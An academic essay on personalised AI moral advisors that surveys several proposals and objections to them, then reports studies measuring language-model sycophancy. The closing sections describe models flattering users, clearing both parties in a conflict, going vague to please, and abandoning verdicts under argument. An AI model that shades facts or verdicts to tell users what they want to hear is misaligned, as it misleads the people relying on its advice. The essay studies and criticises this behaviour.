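Giubilini and colleagues accept that values change and that people often don't know what theirs are. They propose iSAGE (individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics), a hypothetical language model that would infer a person's values from her writings and conduct, including values she hasn't noticed. The user would choose the training material, which could include her reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, questionnaire answers, conversations about dilemmas, speech recordings and behavioural data. Developers would then fine-tune an existing language model by training it further on this material. Her email, financial data and fitness tracker could keep the model's account of her values up to date.

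When a user asked for advice, iSAGE would describe what someone with her history tends to put first and what such a person would probably do. It would also give its confidence and evidence so that she could dispute the answer. Giubilini and colleagues think she could learn something even from a description she rejects, because she would have to consider whether it fits. iSAGE would also point out where her actions depart from her stated values and trace how her priorities have changed. More speculatively, it might predict how a major life event would change them again.

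In one example of how iSAGE would work, Alex cares about family and loyalty. She phones her parents every week and visits every holiday, until a new job brings long hours and frequent travel. iSAGE detects from her calendar and email that her visits are getting further apart, and suggests video calls before her trips. It also reports that over the past year her career has become more important to her relative to family. Alex can then ask herself whether she wants to become a person with those priorities.

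The proposal relies on the inferential view of self-knowledge, which the philosopher Quassim Cassam defends. On this view, people learn many of their values by drawing conclusions from evidence, such as their choices, feelings and imaginings. Other people have access to some of this evidence, so a close friend can notice a pattern that the person has missed. A written record could also correct a person's memory, since people tend to recall their past choices in a self-serving way. Giubilini and colleagues don't reject the traditional view that people discover their values by looking inward. Their proposal requires only that inference is sometimes a good way to find out what one values.

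Giubilini and colleagues also connect self-knowledge with authenticity, or being true to oneself. Some philosophers think a person discovers her true self, and others think she creates it through her choices. Giubilini and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the self is stable enough in the short and medium term to guide choices, while choices and circumstances reshape it over longer periods. They imagine an environmentalist whose family lives a flight away. She has to weigh her carbon footprint against visiting her family, and decide which of the two matters more to who she is.

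A record of her past flights could show that she has always put her family first when she had to choose, which she may not have realised, but it can't show that she should do so again. Queloz similarly objects that a personalised model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". This objection applies more to iSAGE's forecasts of what she will probably do than to the comparison between her words and her conduct, because the comparison leaves the decision open.

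Giubilini and colleagues raise several other objections themselves. A user might come to fit the system's description of her simply because she believed it. An environmentalist who learned how far she had fallen short might give up. Other users might lose confidence in their ability to describe themselves, which Giubilini and colleagues compare to moral deskilling. The system might also draw attention to whatever is easy to measure, or turn moral development into a game. To address some of these worries, they want iSAGE to deliver unwelcome findings without alienating the user, explain its reasoning, and run on secure or local machines to protect her privacy. They leave the rest mainly for further discussion.

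They mention the objection that such systems make individuals responsible for problems with social causes, and it applies rather well to their own example. Alex sees less of her parents because her employer demands long hours, and iSAGE suggests that she schedule more calls. *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), Queloz's commentary on Lang's design, makes the same objection to personalised advisors in general, arguing that they can turn injustice into a self-improvement project.

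The proposal was also untested. Giubilini and colleagues cite Dong, Hu and Collier, who found that language models could use descriptions of users to judge their preferences with over 80% accuracy when the models were confident. That is encouraging, but a prediction about someone's preferences is easier to check than a claim about her commitments, because a person can't always confirm what she is committed to.

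### Lang's Anchoring Problem

An advisor that keeps learning about its user has to decide which changes in her values to accept. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) calls this the Anchoring Problem. The advisor can "chase the horizon" by adopting whatever ideals the user currently professes, or "drop anchor" by holding her to the ones she started with.

Lang thinks the problem is worth solving because personalised advisors have advantages over generic ones, which apply a built-in creed such as Calvinism or Peter Singer's utilitarianism. First, he argues, a user has little reason to choose a generic advisor unless she already accepts at least part of its creed. Most people value many things, such as friendship, freedom and keeping promises, and even a devoted follower of one theory probably disagrees with some of it.

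His second reason resembles Sparrow's claim about particular people. General remarks about the examined life are little help to someone choosing between careers in philosophy, law and botany. She may face what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls a hard choice, in which the options are on a par and she has to make one of them worth choosing by committing herself to it. A personalised advisor can't make that commitment for her, but it can remind her what she has committed herself to before, and why.

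Finally, Lang argues that a personalised advisor can grow with its user. A generic utilitarian advisor would keep defending utilitarianism however long she used it, and would treat her doubts as errors to explain away. This third advantage depends on solving the Anchoring Problem, because an advisor must recognise growth to support it. Lang prefers personalisation only if the problem can be solved.

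In Lang's design, the advisor starts as an ordinary language model and gathers information about the user from interviews, questionnaires and perhaps her online behaviour. Lang favours a mixture of sources because behaviour can be misread and people can be dishonest or mistaken about themselves. The advisor uses this information to build one model of the user as she is, the digital duplicate, and another of the person she wants to be, the aspirational self. It then gives advice meant to narrow the gap between the two.

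Suppose a guest asks the advisor whether to eat the meat dish her generous host has offered. If she aspires to be a strict vegetarian, the advisor will presumably suggest declining. If she only aspires to be more thoughtful about what she eats, it might help her think about the host's feelings and where the meat came from. Now suppose she is a lapsed vegetarian, and when the advisor reminds her of her ideal, she replies that this isn't who she is.

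Lang gives three possible explanations for why a person might disagree with the models about her values. The models may have been wrong about her, they may have been right until her values changed, or they may still be right and she is denying it out of self-ignorance or weakness of will (akrasia). If she is honest and knows herself, "I never believed that" suggests the models were wrong, while "I no longer believe that" suggests she changed her mind. But someone making excuses for herself could say either.

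### Reasoning together

Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the advisor and the user examine the apparent change together and each has to give reasons. In the case of the donor who gives up strict utilitarianism once the advisor tells him how much to give away, the advisor would ask whether he ever really held the theory, what he felt on hearing the advice, and why the theory now seems wrong to him. It might also ask whether he has previously met demands that at first seemed too great. It would then update one or both models, or leave them alone until it knew more.

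The donor has to prove only that his new values are now his, not that they are correct. He needs stronger evidence when the change is large, sudden and poorly explained. The advisor can't veto his decision, but it can decline to change its model of his values without a good reason.

Lang uses Agnes Callard's account of akrasia to decide when suspicion is appropriate. A traveller with one day in a town may have to choose between a hike and a concert, but loving mountains doesn't conflict with loving Beethoven. The vegetarian does have conflicting outlooks. In the one she endorses on reflection, the taste of meat isn't a reason to eat it at all, but in a weaker one that she hasn't shed, it is. Callard thinks that deliberation can't settle this kind of conflict, and that an akratic person acts on the weaker outlook while still endorsing the other.

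Lang thinks the advisor should by default support the outlook a person endorses, but not always. Huckleberry Finn, for example, helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. The outlook he acts on is better than the one he endorses, but an advisor that always supported the endorsed outlook would have told him to turn Jim in.

This design contains a theory of how values change, which the user doesn't supply. Lang admits that the advisor can't be neutral on this subject, and he explains why the user couldn't supply the theory. If she could revise the rules for accepting changes to her values, the advisor would undermine its own authority each time it approved a revision to those rules.

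### Telling a change of mind from a lapse

iSAGE and Lang's advisor can detect that something has changed, but identifying the kind of change is much harder. Alex's calendar would look the same if she had come to care more about her career, if she were neglecting her parents against her better judgement, or if she needed the money. iSAGE's report that family has become a less dominant value for her presupposes the first explanation. Alex can reject that explanation, but only by judging for herself what kind of change has occurred.

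Lang's advisor would at least ask the user how she feels about departing from her old ideal. It would treat a feeling of having betrayed herself as evidence of akrasia, and a feeling of distance from the ideal as evidence that her values have really changed. Lang regards these signs as fallible, and they are probably less reliable than he suggests. People who have sincerely left a strict religion can feel guilty for years when they break its rules, and someone who has only lapsed may feel distant from her ideals until the lapse is over.

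The advisor's detailed record of the user's past views creates another difficulty. Queloz points out that the advisor can always reply that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions, and she may find this hard to resist even when she is right. Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, agrees that she would find it hard to resist, but thinks that she should. Lang argues that she ought to take the record seriously, just as she ought to if thirty friends and relatives produced as much evidence that her present view was out of character.

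The comparison is stronger evidence against a claim that she never held the value than against a claim that she has changed. A woman who has just stopped believing in vegetarianism and one who is merely hungry would both have a long record of believing in it. The 132 occasions show that her view used to be stable, which makes a sudden conversion somewhat less likely, but they are weak evidence of which woman she is. If she had disowned vegetarianism at several earlier dinners and regretted it each time, a lapse would be the more likely explanation. The advisor could also ask her again a week later, with no meat on the table. Lang's rule of withholding an update in doubtful cases allows for this delay, although she still has to answer her host tonight.

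### Whether past conduct reinforces past failings

Like the 2015 system, a model that learns from its user's conduct may also learn her faults. Liu and colleagues describe how this could happen even if the advisor started out well. People are more willing to act on an AI system's judgement when it agrees with their moral and political intuitions. If the advisor learns from which recommendations its user accepts, it will offer more like those and fewer that she dislikes, until it mostly confirms what she already thinks. Liu and colleagues also say that an advisor for police officers would be unlikely to learn ethical treatment of Black citizens from training data based on the history of policing.

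iSAGE is exposed to this when it reasons from the choices a person has made to the choice she would probably make next. For someone who has regularly put off visiting a lonely father, the likeliest next choice is to put it off again. The risk is smaller when iSAGE sets her conduct beside her stated values, because the neglect then shows up as a discrepancy. Giubilini and colleagues also suggest that it could consult models of people she admires, which would bring in standards from outside her own record. But they want it to infer values from behaviour as well, and they don't explain how it would decide whether a repeated failure to visit is a fault or a preference.

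Lang's separation of the two models offers better protection. The user's past failings belong in the digital duplicate, where they show how far she still is from her ideals, and only the ideals belong in the aspirational self. This works as long as the advisor learns those ideals mainly from what she tells it. If it fills gaps in the aspirational self from her online behaviour, her failings can enter through that data. They can also enter through conversation, because a fluent user with a plausible argument for every lapse could repeatedly meet the burden of proof. After enough small revisions, her ideal might look much like the person she already was.

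## When should a moral advisor refuse to adapt to its user?

A user's ideals can be bad from the start. Giubilini and Savulescu raise this objection to their own proposal: if users supply the moral criteria, the advisor works as well for a psychopath as for a saint. Reflecting on surprising advice makes people more moral only if they already have some basic commitment to being moral, and Giubilini and Savulescu accept that many people lack this commitment.

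### Moral filters

They would use moral filters to limit how far the advisor adapts. A pool of experts would help set these filters while allowing the widest possible range of views. The advisor might, for example, avoid giving advice about killing people or stealing.

Giubilini and Savulescu argue that designers can justify filters without first refuting relativism, the view that moral truth depends on a culture or group. A relativist who regards a morality as an agreement among the members of a community can still think some agreements are better than others. They also argue, more practically, that liberal societies already enforce respect, tolerance and the protection of life, even against people who reject these principles. The need for people with different views to live together justifies these rules, regardless of what makes moral claims true. The filters would extend the same approach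 to software.

They admit that killing or stealing is occasionally permissible and perhaps obligatory, for instance to defend someone or to save a person from starvation. The advisor would be unreliable in such cases, but they expect these to be rare, and a user who knows this is no worse off than she would be without the advisor. Better software might eventually distinguish killing a man who is about to blow up a building from killing in a terrorist attack.

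Giubilini and Savulescu reject relativism and see a user-relative advisor as a first step away from it, because the advisor can start from a person's existing moral code and develop it towards standards that people could rationally share. It would do this partly by showing her the full consequences of her actions.

The filters in their example would allow a good deal of wrongdoing. Suppose a man wants his elderly aunt's house, and asks how to make her depend on him by flattering her and gradually turning her against her other relatives. The filters wouldn't stop him, because his plan doesn't require killing or stealing. A filter that did would have to be based on a view about manipulation, including how his plan differs from the behaviour of a charming nephew who visits often with some thought of inheriting.

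The same filters would also block advice that decent people need. A ban on advice about killing would leave a doctor without help when a dying patient asks her to end his life. The experts would also have to decide whether the ban covers ending a pregnancy or slaughtering a pig. Many doctors, pregnant women and farmers face these questions.

### Choosing the filters means taking sides

Liu and colleagues object that programming the filters inevitably favours some moral principles over others, and that there is no consensus on which to favour. They accept that a document such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights could be a starting point, but doubt that any principle holds without exception. A filter against racial discrimination could conflict with a user's wish to support minority-owned businesses, and a filter against all violence would not help someone who could stop an armed attacker.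 Galatolo and colleagues agree that an advisor must reject a principle such as maximising other people's suffering. But designers need a view about right and wrong to decide which principles to reject, and letting users supply the values was supposed to spare them from choosing one.

The charge is correct, but it doesn't seriously weaken Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal, which doesn't need the filters to be neutral. A state also takes a moral side when it forbids murder. Their comparison with liberal institutions is weaker on the question of authority. Laws get some of their authority from citizens' ability to vote out legislators and challenge statutes in court. A panel of experts hired by a company would need a comparable source of authority, and Giubilini and Savulescu don't describe one.

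Liberal laws also mostly restrict what people do, leaving them free to read and argue about almost anything. This suggests that a filter should block help to carry out certain plans but allow discussion of whether the plans are wrong. The advisor would decline to help the nephew isolate his aunt, but it could discuss what he owes her. It could also go through the arguments about assisted dying with the doctor.

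### From adviser to persuader

Giubilini and Savulescu hope their proposed system will be a moral adviser and "perhaps even persuader". This is in tension with their claim that it respects autonomy because it works from the user's own values. A persuader tries to change those values, so it would need a different defence.

A moral advisor can try to persuade its user without violating the user's autonomy, as people often do with each other, by offering reasons that the user can examine and reject. But this works only if the user knows that the advisor is arguing for a position and can find out what opponents of that position think. The persuading chatbot that Teng and colleagues tested would fail the first condition, though its influence didn't extend to participants' judgements about punishment.

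In *AI Moral Enhancement*, Volkman and Gabriels (2023) present a dilemma for any design in which the user makes the final decision. If the system only helps people apply the values they already have, it preserves pluralism but offers little enhancement. If it nudges them towards a particular ethical view, anyone who doesn't share that view must either obey the machine or carry on behaving badly. The second half of the dilemma leaves out the possibility that the user finds the machine's arguments convincing. But its designers would still have to choose which view it should argue for, and Volkman and Gabriels think nobody has enough moral knowledge to make that choice once and for all.

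### Echo chambers and a library of mentors

An advisor that never argues with its user is a problem even if the user is perfectly decent. Galatolo and colleagues warn that it risks becoming "a mere echo chamber", because helping people follow principles they already accept can hardly make them genuinely better morally. The warning is a little overstated, since surprising advice can prompt doubts, as it did for the utilitarian donor.

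In one proposed design, the model works from abstract values, such as loyalty or fairness, that it receives from "the relevant moral authorities" of the population it serves. This exposes users to values other than their own, but it could limit them to values their society already holds. In a caste society, for example, those authorities might well supply the values that keep the castes apart.

Volkman and Gabriels would instead give the user several AI mentors, each representing a different tradition. She could talk to a virtual Socrates, Epictetus or Confucius, and the mentors could argue with one another. Volkman and Gabriels compare the transcript to a book that keeps writing itself, with the user as co-author and final editor, and the whole system to a library. Developers could build the system one mentor at a time. Volkman and Gabriels mention an early example, a version of GPT-3 trained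 on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work. Dennett experts often mistook its output for his own writing.

Volkman and Gabriels model their AI mentors on the history of moral thought, in which people with definite opinions challenged each other. They criticise the Socratic assistant for being too neutral, since the real Socrates had a point of view and was "not a neutral librarian". They would judge the mentors by whether users come to discuss moral questions with more clarity, cogency, depth and sensitivity. They admit that this approach would make moral improvement harder and that a discussion may end without an answer, but they regard the difficulty as part of the training.

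Several mentors counter the echo chamber better than one set of approved values does, because the user can hear objections to a principle from a mentor who rejects it. Lang's complaint that generic advisors appeal only to people who accept their creed also matters less, since the user can learn from a mentor without adopting that mentor's creed. But the user still chooses whom to consult, and a Stoic who talks only to Epictetus remains in an echo chamber. The designers also have to decide which traditions get a mentor, and if they leave out fascism, they are applying a moral filter that they need to justify.

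### Norms that depend on the purpose of a conversation

*In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) also rejects a single standard for everything a chatbot produces, but it doesn't propose a moral advisor. Its norms vary with the purpose of a conversation, not with the user's convictions. If a Catholic and a utilitarian ask whether a chemical is toxic, the answers should meet the same standard of evidence. That standard wouldn't apply if either of them asked for a story in which the chemical turns people blue.

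They begin with a classification of utterances from the philosophy of language, in which each kind has its own standard of validity.

| Kind of utterance | Example | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | "It's raining" | Whether it matches the facts |
| Directive | Advice to seek therapy | Whether it suits the listener's wants or needs and serves an end she has reason to pursue |
| Expressive | "I'm so angry right now" | Whether the speaker has the feeling |
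| Performative | A declaration of war | Whether the words make it so, which requires authority |
| Commissive | A promise to help | Whether the speaker keeps it |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think chatbots should generally be wary of expressing feelings, making official declarations or promising to act, since they may lack the necessary feelings, authority or ability. There are exceptions. For instance, a therapy program might say "I'm sorry to hear that" if this helps the patient and she understands what she is talking to.

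Kasirzadeh and Gabriel then turn to Paul Grice, who described conversation as cooperation towards a shared purpose. Under his four maxims, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and not much more (quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), stay relevant (relation) and be clear (manner). How these maxims apply depends on the kind of conversation, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe ideals for three kinds.

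Scientific conversation aims to explain, predict or control the world, so it needs accuracy, coherence and evidence. These virtues can conflict with simplicity. For example, a straight line may be easier to understand than a complicated curve but fit the data less well. Moral values also affect how much evidence to require. Demanding a great deal of proof before calling a chemical toxic protects its producers but puts the people exposed to it at greater risk.

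Civility is the main ideal in democratic conversation, where people with different beliefs have to cooperate as equals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel tie civility to genuine respect and tolerance rather than to convention, because a hierarchical society's conventions may demand humiliating displays of deference. Creative conversation values originality and relaxes many other norms, so a chatbot can make promises in character or invent facts. Conversations can mix these purposes, as when political satire deliberately breaks the rules of civility.

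Their standard for directives also applies to moral advice, which isn't one of their three cases but consists largely of directives. A directive succeeds if it persuades the listener to act, but it is correct only if the listener "has reason to pursue" its end. An advisor could therefore persuade every user to act and still give bad advice.

The phrase has two readings. On one, a person has reason to pursue whatever her own aims and values support, so an advisor should defer to them. The nephew wants the house and doesn't mind deceiving his aunt, so advice to flatter her would be correct if flattery works. On the other reading, some ends are not worth pursuing even if a person wants them, and the nephew has no good reason to isolate his lonely aunt. The test would then limit which values the advisor may serve, much as a moral filter does. "Wants or needs" is ambiguous in the same way, because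 the listener may need to become a better nephew without wanting to.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't settle which reading is right, but one of their examples shows how much people leave unsaid when they defer. A user who feels bad about the political situation in the Middle East asks a chatbot what to do, and it replies that she should do whatever makes her feel better. Taken literally, the advice would permit her to bully her colleagues. A sensible listener understands that it covers only reasonable activities, such as talking to a friend. Even "whatever you like" relies on shared moral limits, which people notice mainly when someone like the nephew doesn't share them.

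### Pluralism and sycophancy

An advisor can accept a user's values without always telling the user what they want to hear. Suppose a tenant loses her job and falls two months behind on rent, and her landlord asks an advisor whether to evict her. He believes people must keep their agreements whatever happens to them. The advisor replies that by his principles, he may evict her. The tenant, who believes need comes before contracts, asks the advisor about the same dispute. It tells her that by her principles, he ought to wait.

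Under pluralism, both answers can be true, because each describes only what follows from a particular principle, not who is right. If the advisor doesn't mention that its answer depends on that principle, it simply tells the landlord that eviction is right and the tenant that it is wrong. Unless relativism is true, at least one of those answers is false, even though each is the one its recipient hoped for. This is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

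An advisor that qualifies its advice with "by your principles" can still mislead the user by misstating the facts. Suppose a landlord wants to evict a tenant over unpaid rent but believes he should never make anyone homeless. The advisor assures him that she will easily find another flat, although she can afford nothing within fifty miles. "By your principles, you may evict her" is then false, because his principles forbid it. The advisor could also apply his principles inconsistently, for instance by holding the tenant strictly to her agreement to pay rent while excusing the landlord from his agreement to fix the boiler.

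An advisor can adapt to the principles a user holds, but it should refuse to adapt the facts or the logic. If the landlord and the tenant entered the same principles and described the same facts, they should get the same answer. This requirement wouldn't stop the nephew, who could receive honest advice about how to get the house. Stopping him requires moral filters, because better advice would let him do more harm.

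### How often chatbots side with whoever is asking

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, measured sycophancy in moral verdicts by testing eight language models on 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. When the forum had blamed the poster, the models cleared them in 42% of cases on average, with a range from 18% to 65%. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree in a park that had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

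A model can disagree with Reddit without being sycophantic, since the forum can be wrong. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) use a better test, which compares a model's answers to two versions of the same conflict. They took 1,000 conflicts, each told once by the person the forum had cleared and once from the other side. In one conflict, a 15-year-old is angry that his mother went out for drinks without making dinner, while the mother's version describes a much-needed night out with colleagues. The models had to say whether the person asking was at fault, without explaining why, and Klem and Peters counted how often a model cleared both people.

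They ran the test in spring 2026 in two ways, through the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers use and through the ordinary consumer apps.

| Model | Cleared both sides, API | Cleared both sides, app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Pluralism doesn't seem to explain these results, because the models gave unconditional verdicts. But some of the cases in which a model cleared both people may not reflect sycophancy. With only two answers available, a model that found neither person at fault would have to clear both, and the second version of a story can include details that the first leaves out. The percentages therefore probably overstate sycophancy somewhat.

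Those weaknesses can't easily explain the gap between the API and the app, since the models judged the same conflicts in both. Klem and Peters suggest that the apps may contain extra instructions to be warm and supportive, but they couldn't identify the cause. They also suggest that DeepSeek's app is more consistent because Chinese culture places more weight on social harmony. That seems doubtful, since DeepSeek's API cleared both sides far more often than any other API. All four models now have successors, so the figures are better evidence that the setting matters than of how current chatbots behave.

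Chatbots can also please a user by becoming vague. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares seven models' independent assessments of opinions with their replies to the people who held them. When replying to the user, models that had partly agreed with an opinion often endorsed it fully or took no position.

An advisor can reasonably change its verdict if the user has given a good argument. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026), eight models answered 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then read an argument for a different answer and responded again. The models moved readily towards nearby positions. When the argument favoured an answer two points away, for example, 80% of the probability that Qwen-3.7-Max withdrew from its original answer went to the new one. When the argued answer was four or more points away, the models lowered the probability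 of their original answers but put almost none on the new one. They still moved 7% to 24% of the distance towards it, compared with 30% to 50% for nearby positions.

So these models don't simply agree with whatever they read. Wang and Koch think that such patterns can help to separate healthy revision from capitulation. But they also found that differences in the arguments' persuasiveness explained little of the effect of distance, which is a reason to doubt that the models were responding well. An advisor should change its verdict because an argument is good, and a good argument sometimes supports a position far from the advisor's original one.
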